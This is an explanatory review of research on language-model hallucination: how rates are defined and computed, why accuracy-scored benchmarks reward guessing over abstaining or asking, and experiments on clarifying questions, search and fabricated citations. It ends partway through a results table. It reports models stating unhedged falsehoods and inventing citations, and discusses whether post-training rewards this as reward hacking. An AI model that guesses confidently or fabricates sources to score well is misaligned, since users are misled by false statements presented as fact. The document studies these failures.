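# Do AI models hallucinate less when they ask questions or look things up, and do more capable models hallucinate more?

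## What counts as a hallucination and how the rate is calculated

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of what the model writes is correct, but it sometimes presents false or unsupported statements as fact, in the same confident tone as the rest. These statements are called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who had to pay $5,000 after submitting legal research containing invented cases.

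Two commonly proposed ways to reduce hallucinations are to have a model ask the user when a request is incomplete and to have it consult outside sources when it lacks the facts. Testing either one requires counting hallucinations with and without it, and testing whether more capable models hallucinate more also requires a count. However, researchers disagree about which statements qualify as hallucinations, and they use "hallucination rate" for several different fractions.

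### False about the world, or unsupported by a document

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" to mean a confident, plausible falsehood. They asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said "I don't know" or asked for more context.

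In that example, a hallucination is a claim that doesn't match real-world facts, but in an older usage it is output that doesn't match a given document. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the article did not support, even if it happened to be true. The same answer can therefore be a hallucination under one definition and not the other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while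 someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), calls output that contradicts real-world facts a "factuality" hallucination and output that departs from the supplied text a "faithfulness" hallucination.

When a model looks things up, its answer can repeat a document faithfully and still be false, because the document is wrong or out of date. The answer can also be true but go beyond what the document says. A test that checks answers only against the document, or only against the facts, misses one of these problems. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to specify what it takes as true, what the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

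*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from Meta, uses a narrower definition, counting a statement as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but it is consistent with the training data, so the paper classes it as a failure of factual knowledge. A model that describes the stock of "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, is hallucinating. The paper separates the two kinds of error because declining to answer prevents inventions but adds no knowledge, whereas supplying documents does add knowledge.

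This distinction may help a developer find the cause of an error, but it is less suited to judging whether lookup works, because outdated answers are among the errors that lookup should fix. The user who is told "Tokyo" receives a false statement as fact in either case. Outsiders also seldom know what a model's training data contain, so Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia.

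"Confabulation" often means the same thing as "hallucination", but some authors use it only for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that therefore change from one attempt to the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term in this narrower sense.

### Three kinds of missing information

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from training without looking anything up. The name comes from the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Parametric knowledge can be insufficient to answer a question for quite different reasons.

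A user's question may be underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information needed to answer it. For example, the answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if they mean the American state. The fitting response is to ask which Georgia they mean.

The fact may be on record but missing from the model's memory. A model whose training text ends in early 2023 cannot recall who won that year's Nobel Prize in Literature, though the answer, Jon Fosse, is in any news archive. The remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents, by web search or from a fixed collection, and gives them to the model to answer from.

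A question may also have an answer that nobody can know yet, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup when the question is asked in 2026. The remaining option is abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Both the Georgia and the World Cup questions come from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026).

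Each remedy can give a model information that the others can't. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent, a model that can operate tools, helping an airline customer who wants a later flight. In one run, the agent asks the customer for a ticket number that it could have retrieved from the booking system, and the task stalls. In another, it retrieves the reservation and the available flights, never asks what the customer means by "later", which no database records, and books the wrong flight. In the successful run, the agent asks about the preference and then checks eligibility and seats. Asking first makes sense because what an agent needs to look up may depend on what the user meant.

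How often each kind of gap occurs depends on the task. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 events from simulated retail and airline service and found that 89.1% concerned facts about the world and 10.9% concerned the user. Nearly everything relevant to those jobs is in a company database, so the ratio probably does not apply to ordinary chat.

Looking things up can make the other two responses less likely. Xie and colleagues ran nine models with and without search. On underspecified questions that had no single answer, the models withheld a definite answer 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it. For example, a search for the capital of Georgia returns pages about capitals, which don't show whether the user meant the country or the US state.

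Before a model can ask for missing information, it must notice that something is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones, although "underspecified" commonly covers both. The wording of an ambiguous request visibly allows more than one reading. An underspecified request can state the problem clearly but omit a detail needed to solve it, as when a patient describes a symptom but not the medicines they take. Nothing in the wording shows that the detail is missing, so a model can make an assumption about it without saying so.

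Some errors involve no missing information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The word was in the question, so asking the user or searching the web would not have added any information the model needed. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. R1 is a reasoning model, which means its developers trained it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model's outputs, for example for a correct final answer.

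### Calibration

A model needs some measure of how likely its answer is to be right if it is to ask, search or decline at the right moments. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. Kalai and colleagues use the common comparison with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on.

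Calibration differs from knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A well-calibrated model may also state a birthday as fact even when its internal confidence in the date is accurately low. Whether the user sees that guess depends on how low the model's confidence must fall before it declines to answer.

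### Four fractions from one set of answers

Suppose a model receives N questions, answers C correctly and W wrongly, and declines to answer D, so that N = C + W + D.

Coverage is the share of questions that the model attempts, (C + W) / N. It doesn't measure errors, but error rates are hard to interpret without it.

The share wrong is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions (W / N). *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls this its "hallucination rate". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post summarising the work by Kalai and colleagues, also equates hallucination with this error rate.

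Selective risk is wrong answers divided by questions attempted, or W / (C + W). Bang and colleagues report it as the hallucination rate "when not refused".

The guess rate is W / (W + D), wrong answers divided by all questions that the model did not answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, calls this the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* keeps the definition, and *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for healthcare, uses essentially the same one. The 2025 *AA-Omniscience* paper also classes some answers as partly correct, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8, and adds these to the denominator.

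An invented example shows how much the fractions can differ. Models A and B receive the same 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Model B gets 70 right and 24 wrong, and declines 6.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Who calls it the "hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (C + W) / N | 70% | 94% | |
| Share wrong | W / N | 30% | 24% | *When Should LLMs Abstain?*; OpenAI |
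| Selective risk | W / (C + W) | 43% | 26% | Bang and colleagues |
| Guess rate | W / (W + D) | 50% | 80% | Artificial Analysis; *MedMemoryBench* |

From A to B, the share wrong falls from 30% to 24% and selective risk falls from 43% to 26%, while the guess rate rises from 50% to 80%. It would be arithmetically correct to report either that hallucinations fell by a fifth, based on the share wrong, or that they rose by more than half, based on the guess rate.

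This happens because the guess rate covers only the questions a model did not get right. Multiplying the guess rate by the share of those questions gives the share wrong. For A that is 50% of 60 questions, or 30 errors; for B it is 80% of 30 questions, or 24 errors. As a model learns more, it fails on fewer questions, so its guess rate can rise a lot before it gives more false answers. B's 30 failures are also probably harder questions, on average, than A's 60, so the guess rates don't compare the models on the same questions. B may be more inclined to bluff, or its remaining questions may be the ones on which a wrong answer looks most convincing, and the guess rate can't be used to tell which.

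Each fraction suits a different purpose. The share wrong estimates how likely a model is to respond falsely to a question someone is about to ask. Selective risk estimates how likely an answer is to be false once the model has given one. The guess rate helps judge whether a model admits when it doesn't know, which is valuable but narrower than how many false answers reach the user.

The measures diverge in the same way in real results. Bang and colleagues tested two Meta models on short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Selective risk was nearly equal, at 48% for Llama-3.1-8B and 50% for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. But the small model declined 83% of the questions and the large one 20%, so they answered about 8% and 40% of all questions wrongly. The small model got fewer wrong because it declined more often, and it answered only 9% correctly, against 40% for the large model.

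Clarifying questions complicate the count further. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five models 142 factual questions, each in full and with a key detail removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They count a reply that only asks for the missing detail as an abstention. Without the detail, the models asked or declined about a third of the time and were wrong more often when they answered. The share wrong fell from 38.5% to 34.5%, while selective risk rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The guess rate, computed from their figures, fell from about 96% to about 51%.

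Those figures depend on how the replies were labelled. Raters at first marked many replies that only asked for the missing detail as incorrect. A check of the labels reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of which were replies to incomplete questions. Under the original labels, the share of wrong replies to incomplete questions would have been close to double. Because requests for clarification and flat refusals both count as abstentions, none of the four fractions distinguishes between them.

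Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, 100 × (C − W) / N, which gives +10 for Model A and +46 for Model B. A wrong answer cancels a right one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Kalai and colleagues object that the proper penalty depends on the stakes, because an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for a lift. All the fractions above count those two errors equally.

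### Rates per claim in long answers

A biography or a legal memo may contain dozens of statements, so it often can't be graded as simply right or wrong. Evaluators typically have a second model split the text into single checkable claims and test each one against sources. For longer answers, Bang and colleagues report precision, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims they could extract and verify.

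Hallucination rates per claim and per answer are not comparable. If every answer in a test makes 20 claims and exactly one is false, the rate is 5% per claim. It would be 100% per answer under the convention in Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper, which counts a response with one or more falsehoods as an error. A model can also raise its precision by writing only a few safe sentences. To counter this, Bang and colleagues use a second measure that credits supported claims up to a target of 32 per answer, so short answers score lower.

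## The theory of why models guess instead of asking or declining

A model that lacks the information to answer a question could ask for it, look it up or decline, yet it often guesses. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, then at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published the best-known explanation in September 2025. They argue that pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, makes some false statements statistically unavoidable. Later training could remove these, but most tests reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know". They also proposed scoring tests differently, and a version published in *Nature* in April 2026 developed that proposal and added experiments.

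### Why pretraining produces false statements

During pretraining, a model is trained only on text that isn't labeled true or false, and it learns to produce texts with roughly the probabilities they have in the training data. Kalai and colleagues compare this with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine testing this on an even mix of valid texts from the training distribution and randomly chosen errors.

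Any language model can take this test by a simple rule. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but erroneous texts, the rule labels the text valid. Otherwise it labels the text an error. The main theorem links the rule's mistakes to the model's own:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates contains a falsehood, and the misclassification rate is how often the rule mislabels a text. |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and their total probability in the training data. The theorem assumes error-free training data, so the errors in real data should raise the model's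 error rate.

The proof considers the two ways the rule can misclassify a text. If a false text is above the cut-off, the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice its share of the test. If true texts are below the cut-off, the training data put some probability in that region, and when δ is small, the model puts a similar amount there. At most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there can fall on true texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on false texts.

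The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose a model must name the birthdays of people whose dates never appeared in its training data, and it cannot decline. The best it can do is give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error, including the right ones, which make up half the test. The misclassification rate is therefore 50% and δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

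A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs, and the theorem accounts for this through δ. If 90% of the answers to such questions in the training data are dates and 10% are "I don't know", the always-declining model has a δ of 0.9, and the lower bound on its error rate drops just below zero. The bound therefore matters only for models whose δ is small. Pretraining tends to produce such models, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down.

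### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern and cannot be worked out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many of these facts a model will lack. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once, called the singleton rate, indicates how much the training data leave out. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

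"About" covers several correction terms. With N training examples, the theorem gives, with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 7.7% with a million examples and at least about 19% with a billion. This lower bound cannot be much higher than the singleton rate, because the paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above that rate.

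Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, without user questions or the option of declining, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, restates their result as a claim that a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the probability of facts missing from its training data. It also notes that one form of the older bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and colleagues report that an experimental study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely corroborates the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

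The singleton rate explains some errors better than others. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, and capitals appear many times in training text. Models are also notorious for inventing references, which is harder to explain this way. The title of a real paper usually appears several times, on its author's web page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

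That would make invented references a case of a poor model, which is a separate source of error in their framework. They illustrate it with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", such a model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has trained on.

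### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training, the training that follows pretraining, could in principle eliminate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute its failure to do so to the way models are scored.

Most tests report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore expects 0.3 points from guessing and 0 from declining. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". The paper proves more generally that declining is never the best response when a grader gives only 1 or 0 and always gives 0 for declining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

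A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let t be the confidence below which a model should decline, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, while declining still earns 0. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the 30% guess is now worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and the model should decline. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

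Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks to see how common the accuracy rule is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of these, SWE-bench, tests whether a model can repair software and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a failed repair. The tenth, WildBench, uses a second model to grade replies to real users' messages on a 10-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to replies that don't help the user and 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as hallucinations, so a partly invented answer can outscore an honest refusal. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for asking a clarifying question.

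*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that never declining is the best strategy under such grading. But its list of benchmarks is nearly the same, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Telling the model what an error costs

India's engineering entrance exam penalizes wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Students taking those exams know the scoring rule, but the instructions in language model tests usually omit it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule alongside each question. An unsure model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large. They want to add these rules to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

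The experiment used 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. As a safeguard, the model answers each question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table gives the average score per question without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
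| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, which gives developers a reason to leave it out. When the scoring rule was stated, the safeguard raised every score. But these results aren't entirely comparable. When the stated rule carried no penalty for errors, declining made no sense, so the researchers replaced the safeguard with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. And with a penalty of 1, the safeguard helped even when the models weren't told about the penalty, so much of the benefit comes from penalising errors itself.

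Stating the rule helped by itself. Without the safeguard, Grok 4's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 once its instructions mentioned the penalty, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question. They had been told the penalty and still guessed too often, which suggests that bad incentives during the test are only part of the problem, and that the models also misjudge how likely they are to be right or fail to act on that judgement.

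The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a review of the 2025 paper, raises a related objection. In a well-known riddle, a boy is injured in a car crash that kills his father, and the surgeon says "he is my son" because she is the boy's mother. If the mother dies instead, the surgeon is obviously the father, but models have still given elaborate trick answers, such as that the boy has a second mother. A model that mistakes an unfamiliar question for a familiar one won't be uncertain, so no scoring rule will make it decline. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions as a separate cause of error, but their remedy depends on the model recognizing when it is uncertain.

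### What a clarifying question is worth

Kalai and colleagues mention asking questions as one way to signal uncertainty but don't calculate its value. Their scoring rule can easily be extended to do so. As an invented example, suppose a question has two possible readings, and there is a 60% chance the user means the first and a 40% chance they mean the second. The model answers correctly 90% of the time when it knows which reading is meant, and an answer to the wrong reading is always wrong. The model is then right 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time if it guesses the likelier reading, and 90% of the time if it asks first, which adds one turn to the conversation.

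| Response | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the likelier reading | 0.54 | 0.08 | −0.84 |
| Say "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, on a test that allows one reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then answer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, asking is worthwhile if the user minds the extra turn less than losing 0.36 points. With a 3-point penalty, guessing is worse than declining, and asking is worthwhile if the user minds the extra turn less than losing 0.60 points. But most benchmarks allow only one reply, so the test ends before anyone can answer the model's question, and the question counts as a failure. Penalizing errors on these benchmarks makes a question score better than a bad guess, but never better than "I don't know". To reward asking, a test needs a person or program to answer the model's questions.

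Asking helps less when one reading of the question is much more likely than the others. If one reading has a 95% probability, guessing is right 85.5% of the time, and asking raises that only to 90%. Asking also does little for a model that lacks the underlying knowledge. If the model would be right only 30% of the time even after the user's reply, it should still decline at a penalty of 3, and the user has answered a question without getting any benefit. When there are few readings and the answers are short, the model can give an answer for each without asking first, as in "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the US state".

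All of this assumes that the model detects the second reading. If it doesn't, it will estimate a 90% chance of being right when the true figure is 54%, and so will answer even under a 75% threshold. Penalties can discourage a model from guessing when its confidence is low, but they can't make it detect an ambiguity it has missed.

### Search, and context missing from the prompt

Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, citing several studies, but write that it is not a panacea. If a model retrieves a page that gives someone's birthday, it can read the date there, so it no longer matters how often the date appeared in training. But when the search finds nothing useful, a ranking by accuracy still favors guessing over declining. Suppose a model with search finds and correctly reports the answers to 80 of 100 questions, and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others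 correctly. If it guesses, it gets 82 right and 18 wrong on average, and if it declines, it gets 80 right and none wrong.

Kalai and colleagues say much less about missing context. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobile phones. Whether that answer is wrong depends on what the user meant, but the theorem defines errors using only the question and the response. The lower bound therefore doesn't apply to underspecified questions, which are the ones that clarifying questions are meant to fix. Kalai and colleagues suggest extending the model to include hidden context but don't do so. Only their scoring argument covers asking, and it treats a request for clarification like any other failure to answer.

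### What the theory predicts for more capable models

The theory doesn't predict a simple rise or fall in hallucinations as models become more capable. The singleton rate depends on the training text, so making a model larger without changing its data doesn't lower the floor that rate sets on errors. More data may not lower it much either, because new text repeats some facts that had appeared only once but adds others that appear only once. Errors due to poor models should become rarer, as they did when reasoning models learned to count letters.

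Under accuracy scoring, the best strategy is to answer every question, however much or little a model knows. If a model follows this strategy, the share of questions it gets wrong will fall as it learns more, but its guess rate, the fraction of its failures that are wrong answers rather than refusals, will stay at 100%. On this account, a stronger model should mislead people less often on the same questions but be no more likely to decline to answer when it doesn't know.

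A more capable model can get a larger share of questions wrong than a weaker one if the weaker model declined to answer them. OpenAI's post on the work of Kalai and colleagues gives the example of a question in Māori. Declining is an easy decision for a small model with no knowledge of the language, whereas a model with partial knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose the first model declines all of 100 such questions, and the second attempts 80 and gets 50 right and 30 wrong. The second is far more useful, but it gets 30% of the questions wrong, compared with none for the first. A fluent model might get 95 right and 5 wrong. Errors would then rise as a model gains partial knowledge and fall as it approaches mastery.

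That pattern holds only if the model that lacks the knowledge declines to answer, and accuracy scoring discourages declining in weak and strong models alike. According to the same post, judging one's confidence well takes much less computation than being accurate, so a model need not be larger to judge well when to decline. OpenAI's small models o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini have similar accuracy but decline at very different rates.

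### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, Xing reads the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues as proof that hallucinations are "mathematically inevitable". The paper limits that conclusion to base models, which have only been through pretraining. For other models, Kalai and colleagues give a trivial counterexample, a program that answers what it can using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

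Post-training can escape the lower bound because it can make δ, the model's calibration error, large. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. A large δ removes the mathematical guarantee of errors, but it doesn't show that errors fell, because a model that has become overconfident also has a large δ.

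They use "calibration" in two senses, so they can expect a trustworthy model to be poorly calibrated and still want models to decline when their confidence is low. In the theorem, calibration means agreement with the probabilities of the training text, which a model loses if it declines where the text would have supplied a date. After post-training, they want "behavioral calibration", in which a model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and declines otherwise. Testers can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

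Other researchers have tried to prove that no language model can avoid hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a correct answer that some computer program could produce. They show that no model can learn every such program, so a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes related arguments that draw on Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Turing's halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop.

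These proofs show that errors exist but don't show that they are common. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that any model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, but prove that the probability of meeting one can be negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough. Both can be true because infinitely many possible questions can together make up a tiny fraction of those people ask. Their result shows only what is possible in principle, and the data required may be more than exists.

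*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers programs that may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain", and counts only wrong definite answers as hallucinations. A program that always abstains never hallucinates, so the useful question is how much a program can answer without ever being wrong. The paper considers a formal theory of arithmetic that can prove some statements, refute others and do neither for the rest. It shows that no program that always finishes can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, so to avoid all errors, such a program must abstain on some statements that the theory can prove or refute.

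A program that searched for proofs without a time limit would be right whenever it stopped, but on some statements it would run forever. In simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition only, a program can in principle answer everything correctly. The impossibility result therefore reduces to a trade-off between errors and coverage, the share of questions a model attempts. Imamura notes that it does not show how often real models hallucinate. Questions about a birthday or a court case do not run into this limit.

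### Whether benchmarks are to blame

The scoring argument shows what a model would do if it were maximising its test score, but not that benchmarks made today's models guess. Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, and three of the four researchers were at a leading developer when they wrote the original paper, but they offer no experiment in which changing the benchmarks changed how a model turned out after training. Their open-rubric test changed the prompts and scoring for models that were already trained.

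Users may create a similar incentive even without benchmarks. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many people preferred confident falsehoods to explicit admissions of ignorance. If developers train on such preferences, fixing the benchmarks won't be enough. Xing suggests that hallucination may be unfixable for consumers, and The Algorithmic Bridge doubts that competing companies will adopt scoring that draws attention to their products' flaws. These objections concern whether the remedy will be adopted, not the arithmetic behind it. Kalai and colleagues concede that their approach is limited in practice because users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask something.

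The most direct test of the incentive explanation had mixed results. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested twelve versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Some of these rates may be too high, because the model that checked the citations sometimes failed to confirm real works. Still, gaps in memory alone can't easily explain such a large rise, since the post-trained models started from the same pretrained ones.

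Asking for citations made the difference larger because it sharply raised fabrication in post-trained models but not in the original base models. The gap between the two groups was 47.8 percentage points. Asking for longer answers without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't account for the result. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without telling it whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

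Naboulsi's experiment used questions with well-known sources, questions with real but obscure ones, and questions with none. Before running it, Naboulsi registered a prediction that if training had rewarded fabrication, post-training would increase fabrication most on the questions that invited it most. The increase showed no such pattern, even with three more model versions included. A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model told to supply citations may do so whether or not it has learned any real ones. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven, and that settling it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

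## Tests of whether models ask when a question is incomplete

Without special instructions, models usually don't ask clarifying questions, which limits how many hallucinations such questions can prevent. In the two main experiments, models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time when the wording showed that something was missing. When an ambiguous question seemed complete, they asked at most about 5% of the time.

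### The same question with and without a key detail

Sadi and colleagues asked each of their 142 questions both in full and without its referent (the person, place or thing it is about). Because they compared the two versions of each question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. They also registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any replies, which left them less room to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

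Of the questions, 78 covered general knowledge and 64 came from tests of clinical knowledge, law and popular misconceptions. The five models, which anyone can download, were Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Together they gave 710 replies to the full questions and 710 to the shortened ones. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

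| Reply | Full question | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 425 | 226 |
| Wrong | 273 | 245 |
| Asked or declined | 12 | 239 |

The models asked for the missing detail or declined on 33.7% of the shortened questions. Attempted answers fell by a third, from 698 to 471, but errors fell by only a tenth. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore fell, while selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

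The net drop of 28 errors combines two larger changes in opposite directions. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. Removing the detail turned 97 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, adding 77 errors. In another 229 cases, a model answered the full question but asked or declined when the detail was missing. The published counts imply that about 106 of those 229 answers to the full question were wrong, so asking or declining removed about that many errors.

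The other 123 or so were right. Nobody replied to the models' questions, so the study can't show how many of these right answers the models would have recovered by asking for clarification. If replies had restored the models' accuracy to its level with the full wording, they would have been right about 54% of the time.

These counts also show that the models tended to ask about questions they were worse at anyway. They got about 46% of those wrong in full form, compared with about 36% of the questions they answered both times. Removing the detail raised the error rate on the second group to about 52%, a somewhat bigger increase than in the headline figures.

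A guess does less damage if the user can tell that it is a guess, so Sadi and colleagues recorded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Across full and shortened questions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Most of these were plain statements that looked like the correct answers. Few were emphatic, and some contained weaker qualifiers such as "likely", which the researchers didn't count as hedges.

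Answers with a hedge were wrong more often than answers without one, 64.0% of the time compared with 40.2%. But the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A text search found that only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions named the person or thing the model had assumed the question was about, or mentioned that something was missing. A user who asks "Of which tribe was this chief?" and gets the name of a tribe usually couldn't tell which chief the model had assumed.

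| Model | Asked or declined, detail removed | Selective risk, full question | Selective risk, detail removed | Wrong answers with no hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
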